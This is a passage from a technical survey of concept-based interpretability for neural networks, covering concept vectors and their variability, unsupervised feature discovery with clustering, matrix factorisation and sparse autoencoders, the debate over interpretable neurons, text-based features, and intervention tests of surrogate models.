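That may be true, but errors in reading the concepts could also lower fidelity. In a quarter of the test pictures, at least four of the 112 concepts were misread. A logistic regression given the correct concept labels identified 96.4 per cent of the birds, and 32 concepts were enough for over 96 per cent. The concepts can therefore distinguish the species, though the network may distinguish them in some other way.

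A comparison in the same study makes the surrogate's fidelity score harder to interpret. A separate network, which other researchers had trained on the true labels to predict the concepts and then the species, agreed with the bird network on 77.5 per cent of the pictures. It matched the bird network's answers more often than the surrogate did, although it had not been trained on them. Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so fidelity on the pictures the bird network gets wrong would be more informative.

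### Why the vectors vary

In the survey by Houben and colleagues, Schwalbe notes that supervised extraction methods differ in fidelity. Even with one method, the result depends on choices that readers of the explanation never see.

#### The layer

Kim and colleagues could read colours accurately from every layer, whereas people and objects became easier to read in later layers. Even when a concept is readable in several layers, its apparent effect may differ between them. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) created pictures of coloured, patterned shapes so that they knew which properties determined the correct label. When they applied TCAV to the label "solid red squares", crosses appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, even though the classifiers for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer.

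Nicolson and colleagues also prove that vectors from two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers takes a very special form, which is unlikely in real networks. Outright contradictions between layers were uncommon, though. On a scale from 0, where an effect is positive in half the layers and negative in the other half, to 1, where it has the same sign in every layer, the average was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the ResNet-50, 14 per cent of the scores were 0.5 or lower. They recommend computing vectors for several layers, which would also be a sensible check before trusting the signs in a surrogate.

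#### The training run

Most methods compute a concept's vector by contrasting examples of the concept with random images, so a new random draw gives a new vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that one run might give a TCAV score of 0.7 and the next 0.5, which would lead to different conclusions. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments with images, tables, text and image-text models agreed with this result.

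The TCAV score may still be unstable, because it counts only whether each effect is positive. If the effect is close to zero for many pictures, a tiny change in the vector can flip their signs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging TCAV scores over several runs. A surrogate's features depend on the vector itself, and for that they recommend one run with as many random examples as possible. They also suggest replacing the classifier with the average activations with the concept minus the average activations without it. This is about 46 times faster than logistic regression, and at least as stable for the same computing time.

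#### The examples

Repeated runs cannot correct for misleading concept examples. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' data sets, the only red shapes were triangles. The label "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, and the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. TCAV still gave "red" a high score, because the vector for red partly represented triangles. A surrogate with "red" among its features could have the same error. Position can cause a similar problem, since examples with stripes only on the left produce a vector for stripes on the left.

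The choice of contrasting pictures also affects how accurately a concept is detected. For a network that detects skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues trained classifiers to find vectors for medical signs, such as irregular streaks, using 70 pictures per concept. When the contrasting pictures were random, the classifiers were right 50 to 65 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. When experts had labelled the contrasting pictures as lacking the sign, accuracy was 60 to 75 per cent. Classifiers for irrelevant things, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80 to 90 per cent. A surrogate built on these features might therefore give rulers too much weight, just as the well-detected oven displaced the kettle in the earlier example.

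In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much a concept's vector changes when the examples come from a different dataset. They explained the same scene-classification network with examples from ADE20k and from Pascal, two parts of the Broden dataset. For 32 concepts that could be learned reasonably well from both, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.09.

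This figure may exaggerate the disagreement. If two neurons always have equal activations, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0 but give every picture the same score. The surrogates that Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted are more direct evidence, because they were weighted sums of concepts that people had labelled in the pictures and did not depend on concept vectors. For the scene "hockey arena", the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For cornfields, the list from Pascal also included "dog", which appears in 12 per cent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

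They also question whether networks really build their answers from concepts. On a scale where 100 per cent is perfect, the median score for recognising a Broden concept was 7.6 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for a scene. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network could hardly recognise bathrooms by first finding bathtubs if it finds bathtubs less reliably. However, the comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because the scene network was trained to recognise scenes, whereas the concept classifiers were linear models on top of a network trained for something else.

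### How many concepts can people use?

A hidden layer can supply hundreds of concept vectors, far more than a readable surrogate can use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this limit with 125 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture and a list of concepts, and ticked the ones they could find. The surrogate's formula then turned the ticks into scores for four possible scenes. Another group instead saw ten example pictures of each scene and guessed the network's answer directly.

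| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Seconds per picture | Network's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 | 60.0% |

The researchers used only pictures for which the surrogate, given the correct concepts, matched the network. If people had ticked exactly the right concepts, the first three figures in the last column would all have been 100 per cent. The entire shortfall came from people misjudging which concepts were present, and someone who knows what "sconce" means can evidently still miss one in a picture.

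Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how accurate each was. About 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore propose a maximum of 32. This limit is rough, because participants could not choose a number between 32 and 64, and developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

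*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) adopts 32 concepts as a strict upper bound and reports that most of its explanations use eight or fewer. It cites participants' accuracy as highest with eight concepts, but the lead over 32 was only 1.2 percentage points, while individual participants' scores varied by more than 20 points.

### Replacing hand labels

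Someone has to label the examples, and the amount of work varies widely. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept, while Rabold and colleagues needed the exact area of each part marked in 452 pictures. For the birds, Kazhdan and colleagues used 15 labelled pictures of each species. With 200 species and 112 concepts, that makes 336,000 yes-or-no labels. Researchers also tend to choose concepts that already have labels, which is why Broden appears in so many of these studies.

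Vision-language models can now do much of the labeling. CLIP, for example, converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the picture. To label pictures for stripes, one compares each picture with a phrase such as "a photo of something striped" and takes the best matches as positive examples. A language model can propose the list of concepts. The rest of the procedure is the same as with hand labels, so the concept vector still comes from the activations of the network being explained, unlike in methods that use a second network's detections as the features.

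How much the labelling errors matter depends on their pattern. Take the subtraction method, and suppose that a share p of the pictures labelled "stove" really contain a stove, as do a share q of those labelled "no stove". If the errors are random, the vector becomes

v = (p − q) × (average activations with a stove − average activations without)

With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and a true difference of (2, −1), the result is (1.6, −0.8). This vector is shorter than the true difference but points in the same direction, so the scores are unchanged after rescaling. Collecting more pictures makes up for the extra noise, and this takes little work when the labels are automatic.

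Systematic errors are much worse. Suppose the labelling model recognises kitchens, and half the pictures it labels "stove" are kitchens without one. Suppose also that the average activations are (2, −1) for pictures with a stove, (0, 3) for kitchens without one, and (0, 0) for pictures labelled "no stove". The vector is the average of the first two, (1, 1), which gives an average score of 1 to pictures with a stove and 3 to kitchens without one. More pictures would only make this wrong vector more stable, and its accuracy could look excellent if measured against the same automatic labels.

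People therefore still need to check a sample by hand for every concept. If 90 of 100 pictures labelled "stove" are labelled correctly, the true share is probably between about 84 and 96 per cent. The ten errors are also worth examining, because if all ten show kitchens without stoves, that would suggest a systematic fault. Hand labels are also imperfect. Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study missed more than a quarter of the concepts even when they had only eight to look for.

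Newer concept methods still need this check. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes two of them, CBM-zero and FACE, using a general scheme for explanations. CBM-zero builds a map between the network and a set of concepts, and people then inspect the converted model. Zhong argues that such an explanation must establish both what the concepts mean and how they relate to the predictions. If a vector labeled "stove" responds to kitchens, the concept's meaning has not been established, even if a surrogate that uses the vector matches the network perfectly.

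## What features can be found in hidden layers without labels?

Concept vectors measure only the concepts that somebody thought of and collected examples for. If a network recognises basketball pictures by the players' shirts and nobody has listed shirts as a concept, an explanation from a surrogate built on concept vectors cannot include shirts. Researchers can also use a program to find recurring patterns in the activations first, then have people or a language model name them. Nobody has to label examples beforehand, but some of the patterns may have no good name.

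### Clustering patches of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, do this with a program called ACE, which works on one label at a time:

1. It takes 50 pictures with that label and cuts each into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to catch objects, parts and textures.
2. It enlarges every piece to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network and records the activations of one late layer.
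3. It groups the pieces with k-means, a standard program that places a chosen number of centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. Pieces with similar activations end up in the same group.
4. It discards pieces that lie far from their centre.
5. It treats each group as a set of examples for a concept and ranks the groups with TCAV.

For a new picture, one can cut out the pieces in the same way, assign each to its nearest group, and use the list of groups that occur as φ(x).

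Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 labels of an ImageNet network. For "basketball", the most important group showed the players' jerseys, not the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of 50 training pictures, which explains how the network could have learned to associate jerseys with the label.

They also asked about 30 people to find the odd one out among six pieces, five of them from the same group. People were right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less often on what to call a group. When participants described one in a single word, an average of 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The choice of name would matter in a surrogate, because a picture of somebody's back contains a person but no face.

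### Splitting activations into parts that add up

K-means puts each piece in exactly one group, even if the piece shows both grass and fur. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) points out this limitation, and also that the filler ACE puts around a cut-out piece can affect the activations. CRAFT instead uses rectangular crops, which need no filler, and lets a crop contain several concepts in different amounts.

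They write the activations of all the crops into a table A, with one row per crop and one column per neuron. A program then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, without any negative numbers, so that

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one crop contains. Non-negative matrix factorisation chooses U and W to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the two sides.

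Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the program finds the vector (2, 1) for a concept that looks like fur and (0, 1) for one that looks like grass. A crop with activations (4, 5) then contains two units of fur and three of grass, because 2 × (2, 1) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 5). If the tables could contain negative numbers, a crop might come out as a lot of fur minus some grass, which is hard to picture. For a new picture, the program keeps the concept vectors W fixed and solves for the amounts, which are the surrogate's features.

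Late layers tend to merge different things that share a label, so some concepts found there are mixtures. To split a mixed concept, Fel and colleagues take the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest and repeat the factorisation on those crops in an earlier layer, where the parts may still be separate.

In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. But "ski pants" is their interpretation of the image crops. If they had written "padded trousers", the feature would have correctly described the astronaut's clothing, and only the step from trousers to shovel would have looked wrong.

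### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering and factorisation were the two usual ways of finding concepts without labels when *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reviewed the field. CRAFT looks for far fewer concepts than the layer has neurons. Sparse autoencoders usually look for more concepts than neurons because of the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few of the concepts occur at once.

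Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe the version that many later studies build on. Let h be a layer's list of activations for one token. The encoder computes the value of feature i as

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and b and cᵢ are constants. The decoder tries to rebuild h from the features:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

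Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the hidden representation, much like a concept vector. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following sum small, averaged over a very large number of activations:

(squared distance between h and ĥ) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second makes it costly to use many features at once.

To see how the second term works, suppose there are two neurons and three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b = 0. The decoder can rebuild the activations (3, 4) from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 units of the third direction alone, with a penalty of 5λ. If the two neurons are often active in this proportion, training will favour the third direction, and the autoencoder will represent them with one feature instead of two. The penalty also makes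 the values slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, the sum is smallest at 4.9 units instead of 5.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the detailed analysis covers one with 4,096. They looked for a single measure of an autoencoder's quality but found none satisfactory.

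Accurate reconstruction evidently does not guarantee that each feature matches a simple concept. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. It reproduced 99.8 per cent of the variance in the test activations, yet one of the features Sharma chose as readable was active mostly on rear landing gear, sometimes on engines, and only for the Boeing 737. If a surrogate used this feature under the label "landing gear", its explanations would be wrong for the 737's engines and for the landing gear of every other aircraft.

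### Does training find the same features again?

Training an autoencoder starts from random values, so a second run could produce different features. Earlier studies reviewed in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting values had substantially different features, although each run's features together covered much the same space. One of these studies found that the features that differed between runs carry little information about the activations or the network's predictions.

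Different features that cover the same space can still give a surrogate different reasons. Suppose a network's output is 10 times the activation of the first of two neurons. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) as features, a weighted sum gets the weights 10 and 0, so only one feature matters. With (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the weights are 6 and −8, and both matter. Either surrogate has an R² of 1. (The example ignores the rule that an autoencoder's features cannot be negative.)

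Ghosh and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects which features an autoencoder learns. They trained autoencoders on activations from 5 million to 50 million tokens and paired their features one to one with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million. For one design, applied to the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features had a strict match at 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent at 50 million. The smaller autoencoders rebuilt activations almost as well as the large one, so accurate rebuilding is weak evidence that a feature would reappear. More data did not reliably make features easier to describe.

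These percentages compare different amounts of data, so part of the mismatch comes from the data rather than chance. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links a feature's stability to how densely other features surround it. One precaution for a surrogate is to train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur, which takes extra computing time but no labels.

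### How a feature gets its name

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so language models now name most of them. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They pick ten documents in which the feature ranges from inactive to very active, mark the words where it is active, and ask a language model for a description of at most 20 words. To check the description, they show it to the model with 50 documents and ask it to sort them by how active the feature should be. The score is the correlation between the predicted order and the true order, so a perfect description scores 1.

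A description can pass this check and still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on the word "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If "Tom" appears nowhere else in the documents, the description "the word Tom" scores 1, but it would fail on a new text about Tom Hanks. They turned some of their descriptions into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of these descriptions matched the activity almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

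A feature or neuron may also need more than one description. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), methods that allow only one description produce vague generalisations when a feature or neuron is active in several unrelated situations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching each concept to its best feature can give different pairs from matching each feature to its best concept. For example, feature 17 might be the closest match for "dog" even though "pet" describes feature 17 better.

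They also analyse a problem called absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for dogs and another for poodles. Because the penalty discourages using both at once, the dog feature may be inactive whenever the poodle feature is active. The dog feature's most active examples would all show dogs, so people would name it "dog". A surrogate using it would then classify poodles as not dogs.

#### What activates a feature and what it does

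Most names describe the inputs that activate a feature. One can also increase a feature's value by hand and see which words the language model becomes more likely to write. In *From Input to Output* (September 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues used a language-model agent to write both kinds of description for 250 features of Gemma-2-2B. Both descriptions passed the tests for 215 features. The input tests, for example, required that at least 80 per cent of the texts expected to activate the feature did so, and that at least 80 per cent of similar texts not expected to activate it left it inactive.

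In 70.7 per cent of these 215 features, the two descriptions meant different things:

| Relation | Share | Active on | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No known connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The 70.7 per cent depends on how strictly one compares meanings. Someone might well treat tourism and tourist destinations as the same concept, and Liu and colleagues made these judgements themselves with help from a language model. The 7 per cent is more worrying, but it is only 15 features.

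A surrogate should name a feature after the inputs that activate it, because the reader has to know when the feature is active. The feature's weight should describe its effect on the output. "Progress raises the probability of 'whilst'" sounds strange, but it may be true of the network. If the surrogate instead called the feature "British spelling", readers would look for British spelling in the text and misjudge the feature's value.

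### Surrogates built on features without labels

Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, built a complete surrogate from clusters. They chose four layers of a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as horses and frogs. For each layer, they trained an encoder that assigns a picture to 15 clusters with some probability. The surrogate then computes

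probability of a label = sum over clusters of (share of the cluster's training pictures with that label) × (probability that the picture belongs to the cluster)

and averages the results over the four layers. If a picture belongs with probability 0.8 to a cluster that is 90 per cent horses, and with probability 0.2 to one that is 40 per cent horses, that layer's estimate for "horse" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

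The surrogate agreed with the network on 92.3 per cent of the test pictures. On a harder data set with 20 classes, where the network was right only 59 per cent of the time, agreement fell to 61 per cent.

The clusters have no names, so a reader has to look at typical pictures to interpret them. In the earliest layer, these pictures mostly share colours and outlines, and a cat and a frog can fall into one cluster because both are greyish green. In the last layer, a cluster may contain only horses seen from one side. Such a cluster nearly contains the answer, so some of the 92.3 per cent probably comes from features that explain little, like using a network's other output probabilities to explain "dog". In Liu and Arık's user studies, people found the pictures the method retrieved similar to a test picture, and seeing such pictures raised their trust in a network that detects defects in tiles,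 though people can trust a prediction more without knowing how the network made it. The studies do not settle whether people can understand what the clusters represent.

#### Replacing the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier is already a weighted sum, but of far too many features. In the ImageNet network that Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) studied in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, each label has a weight for each of 2,048 activations. They kept the rest of the network and fitted a new last layer with a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. With about 20 to 30 activations per label, accuracy fell only from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent.

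Keeping the original layer and listing only its ten largest weights per label would leave out much more than a top-ten list for the new layer does. With ten activations per label, accuracy dropped to 58.5 per cent for the original layer but only to 69.8 per cent for the new one.

The activations still need descriptions, so Wong and colleagues generated pictures that activate each one strongly and used LIME to find the superpixels or words it depends on. In their main test, people saw five activations that the model used for an unnamed label, with their weights, and picked which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that label. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time with the new layer and 35.6 per cent with the original one, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. This is better evidence of readability than ratings, because people had to predict the model's behaviour and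 could not rely on common sense without knowing the label.

The same approach suggested a fault in a language model that other researchers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of a toxic comment. Wong and colleagues replaced the model's last layer with a sparse one and found many such mentions among the words associated with its "not toxic" activations. Adding "christianity" to one toxic sentence lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, enough to change the prediction to "not toxic". This shows the fault only in the model with the new layer. Because that layer was fit to the task's true labels rather than the old layer's outputs, its fidelity to the original model needs a separate check.

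#### Replacing the middle of a language model

Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing method uses a surrogate called a replacement model, which is a copy of a language model with transcoder features in place of the neurons in its MLPs. MLPs are blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers, which move information between tokens. A transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using only a few active features at a time.

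To explain one answer, researchers fix the attention pattern for that prompt and add whatever the transcoders got wrong as error terms. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, so researchers can draw a graph of which features led to which. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph can show a "Texas" feature between "Dallas" and "Austin". The error terms make the replacement match the original model on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. The graph also explains less when more of the answer depends on the error terms.

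#### Detecting machine-written text

Dugan and colleagues, in work published in October 2026, built detectors that come closest to an ordinary surrogate with named features. They trained Gemma-2-2B to tell machine-written from human text, ran sparse autoencoders on four of its layers, and recorded each feature's highest value in a document. They then dropped every feature whose description scored 0.7 or less and fitted a logistic regression to the remaining features. Each explanation lists the features that contributed most, with their descriptions.

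The table gives the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100, on texts like those used for training and on three collections of unfamiliar texts.

| Detector | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar 1 | Unfamiliar 2 | Unfamiliar 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Named features of the trained network | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
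| Named features of the original Gemma | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Grammar and punctuation counts | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The classifier on the trained network's features and the network itself do badly on the same collection, which suggests that the classifier kept much of what the network learned, including its faults. But F1 compares each with the true answers rather than with the other, and at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent the classifier caught fewer machine-written texts than the network in all four collections. The classifier on the original Gemma's features did better on unfamiliar texts. It may be the better detector, but it does not explain the trained network, because its features come from the model before it learned the task.

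Every trained classifier was almost perfect on academic peer reviews, and the feature descriptions helped explain why. One feature, active on double colons after bold headings, appeared in 54,293 machine-written reviews and 11 human ones. Others marked the word "thorough" in machine-written reviews and sentences beginning with "I" in human ones. That these features are easy to understand doesn't settle whether they justify accusing a student or reviewer, but it at least allows somebody to object.

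### Are single neurons enough?

Autoencoders take computing time, rebuild activations imperfectly and may change between runs. A network's own neurons have none of these faults, but researchers turned away from them because many are polysemantic, meaning they are active on unrelated things. In the small model of Bricken and colleagues, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a surrogate used that neuron as a feature, the feature's name would have to cover all four.

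Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, each is followed by a different word, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three words otherwise. Its average loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a network's design would not make its neurons readable, and that a learned set of features was needed.

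#### The case for neurons

Four studies from 2026 dispute this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons should have used the activations of individual MLP neurons instead of the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between "is" and "are" when all other units are held at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller with activations than with outputs. With a better way of ranking the units, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which is similar to the number of autoencoder features needed.

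That result concerns the number of neurons, and 200 neurons could still all be hard to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the stronger argument that most neurons are readable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In an improved version of InceptionV1, an image classifier that had supplied famous examples of mixed neurons, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to read, compared with almost none in the original.

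Cammarata attributes this to neurons learning to detect additional, related features during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the end result would call it polysemantic. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single function. A surrogate's reader may be stricter than Cammarata about this, because no single name covers both "iy" and "do it yourself", even though the neuron learned one from the other.

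The companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports measurements from a larger Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations it studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a language model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, though, and the description "the word Tom" would also pass that test. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

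Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron's output has one clear meaning, but someone reading a surrogate has to judge the feature from the inputs that activate it, which include both Bible questions and hacking questions. Liu and colleagues found the same mismatch between inputs and output in autoencoder features.

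Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons chosen without labelled examples detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

#### Replies and middle positions

Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputed this result after repeating the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. The number of neurons, rather than the share, determines how much a surrogate's reader has to take in. Even in the Goodfire test, 320 of 4,096 neurons stayed on in each layer, ten times the 32 concepts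 that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed as a maximum. Explaining a single narrow answer takes fewer neurons than running the whole model, but Arora and colleagues still needed 200, which is a long list to read.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that people study networks partly to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet. How readable neurons look depends on the texts used to test them, and ordinary texts may contain few examples of the behaviour that matters most.

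Neither reply shows that autoencoder features are better. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, noted in March that their supposed advantage over neurons had not been tested with a quantitative comparison. The strongest argument for learned features may now be that an explanation needs fewer of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", but also discusses features, such as particular pairs of words, that appear as small groups of neurons firing together. A transcoder can merge such a group into one unit, which could explain why its graphs are more compact. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split up a neuron's weights instead of merging neurons. They search for directions that stand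 out strongly for a few words of the vocabulary, without running the model on any text.

For a surrogate, this suggests trying neurons first. They require no training, the network itself computes them, and they stay the same when the analysis is repeated. If too many neurons are mixed or the list becomes too long, the extra work of learning a set of features is easier to justify.

### Can text serve as a feature?

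Features that are already sentences would not need naming. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces an autoencoder's list of features with a written paragraph. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from that text alone. Both are trained to minimize the squared distance between the original and predicted activations.

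The two models could meet this goal using a code that people can't understand. The researchers therefore first train both on ordinary summaries of the text the model has just processed, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language. The texts recover about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries alone, and 60 to 80 per cent after full training.

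In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it". The text for the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time.

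A paragraph must be turned into features before a weighted sum or a decision tree can use it. One way is to ask whether it mentions a certain thing, which gives a yes-or-no feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this on a small scale when an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They searched the texts for names of languages and found that the language of the answer was mentioned well before the model began to write in it. A surrogate could use a feature such as "the text mentions Russian", which is easy to understand, to predict the language of the answer.

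The verbalizer's texts can include invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the text may name a king who does not appear in the passage. The theme is usually right even when the detail is wrong, so broad features such as "mentions royalty" should be more reliable than specific ones. Claims that recur in the texts for several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The verbalizer's wording is partly random, so the same activation can produce different texts, and a feature might be 1 on one run and 0 on the next. Averaging over several texts would reduce this variation, but the feature would then become something like "the share of descriptions that mention Russian", which measures the verbalizer as well as the network.

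## How can one tell whether the network uses the extracted features?

A feature can have an accurate name, and a surrogate built on it can match the network closely, even if the network's answer depends on something else. Rabold and colleagues' rules about faces left this possibility open, because a network could have sorted the faces correctly without using the nose.

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cow. One of its layers has two neurons. The first is 1 if the picture contains grass and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for cows. The later layers ignore the first neuron and compute 0.1 + 0.8 × (second neuron). In a collection of 200 pictures, half show a cow on grass and half show neither. Someone builds a surrogate with "grass" as its only feature and checks three things:

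| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is grass detectable in the layer? | Predict from the activations which pictures contain grass | Right for all 200 pictures |
| Does the surrogate match the output? | Compare 0.1 + 0.8 × grass with the network's output | R² of 1 |
| Does changing the feature change the output as the surrogate predicts? | Set the first neuron to 0 in a picture of a cow | The surrogate predicts a drop from 0.9 to 0.1, but the network stays at 0.9 |

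More pictures of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because a network that used only grass, or half grass and half cow, would give the same outputs for all of them. To tell these networks apart, one needs a picture that shows grass without a cow or a cow without grass, or an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing and running the network again.

### Changing a feature and running the network again

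One can intervene on the input or on the activations. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) intervenes on the input and defines a concept's effect as the change in output caused by adding or removing the concept. It proposes this measure to remedy a weakness of TCAV, which can attribute one concept's influence to another that usually accompanies it. Nicolson and colleagues' red triangles also illustrate this weakness.

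Removing a feature from the input can fail as a test when the network can infer that feature from the rest of the input. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes this problem for language models, where a model may still infer a person's race from their name after the race is deleted from a question. Replacing the race with a different one is safer, because the model may then use the stated race instead of inferring one from the name.

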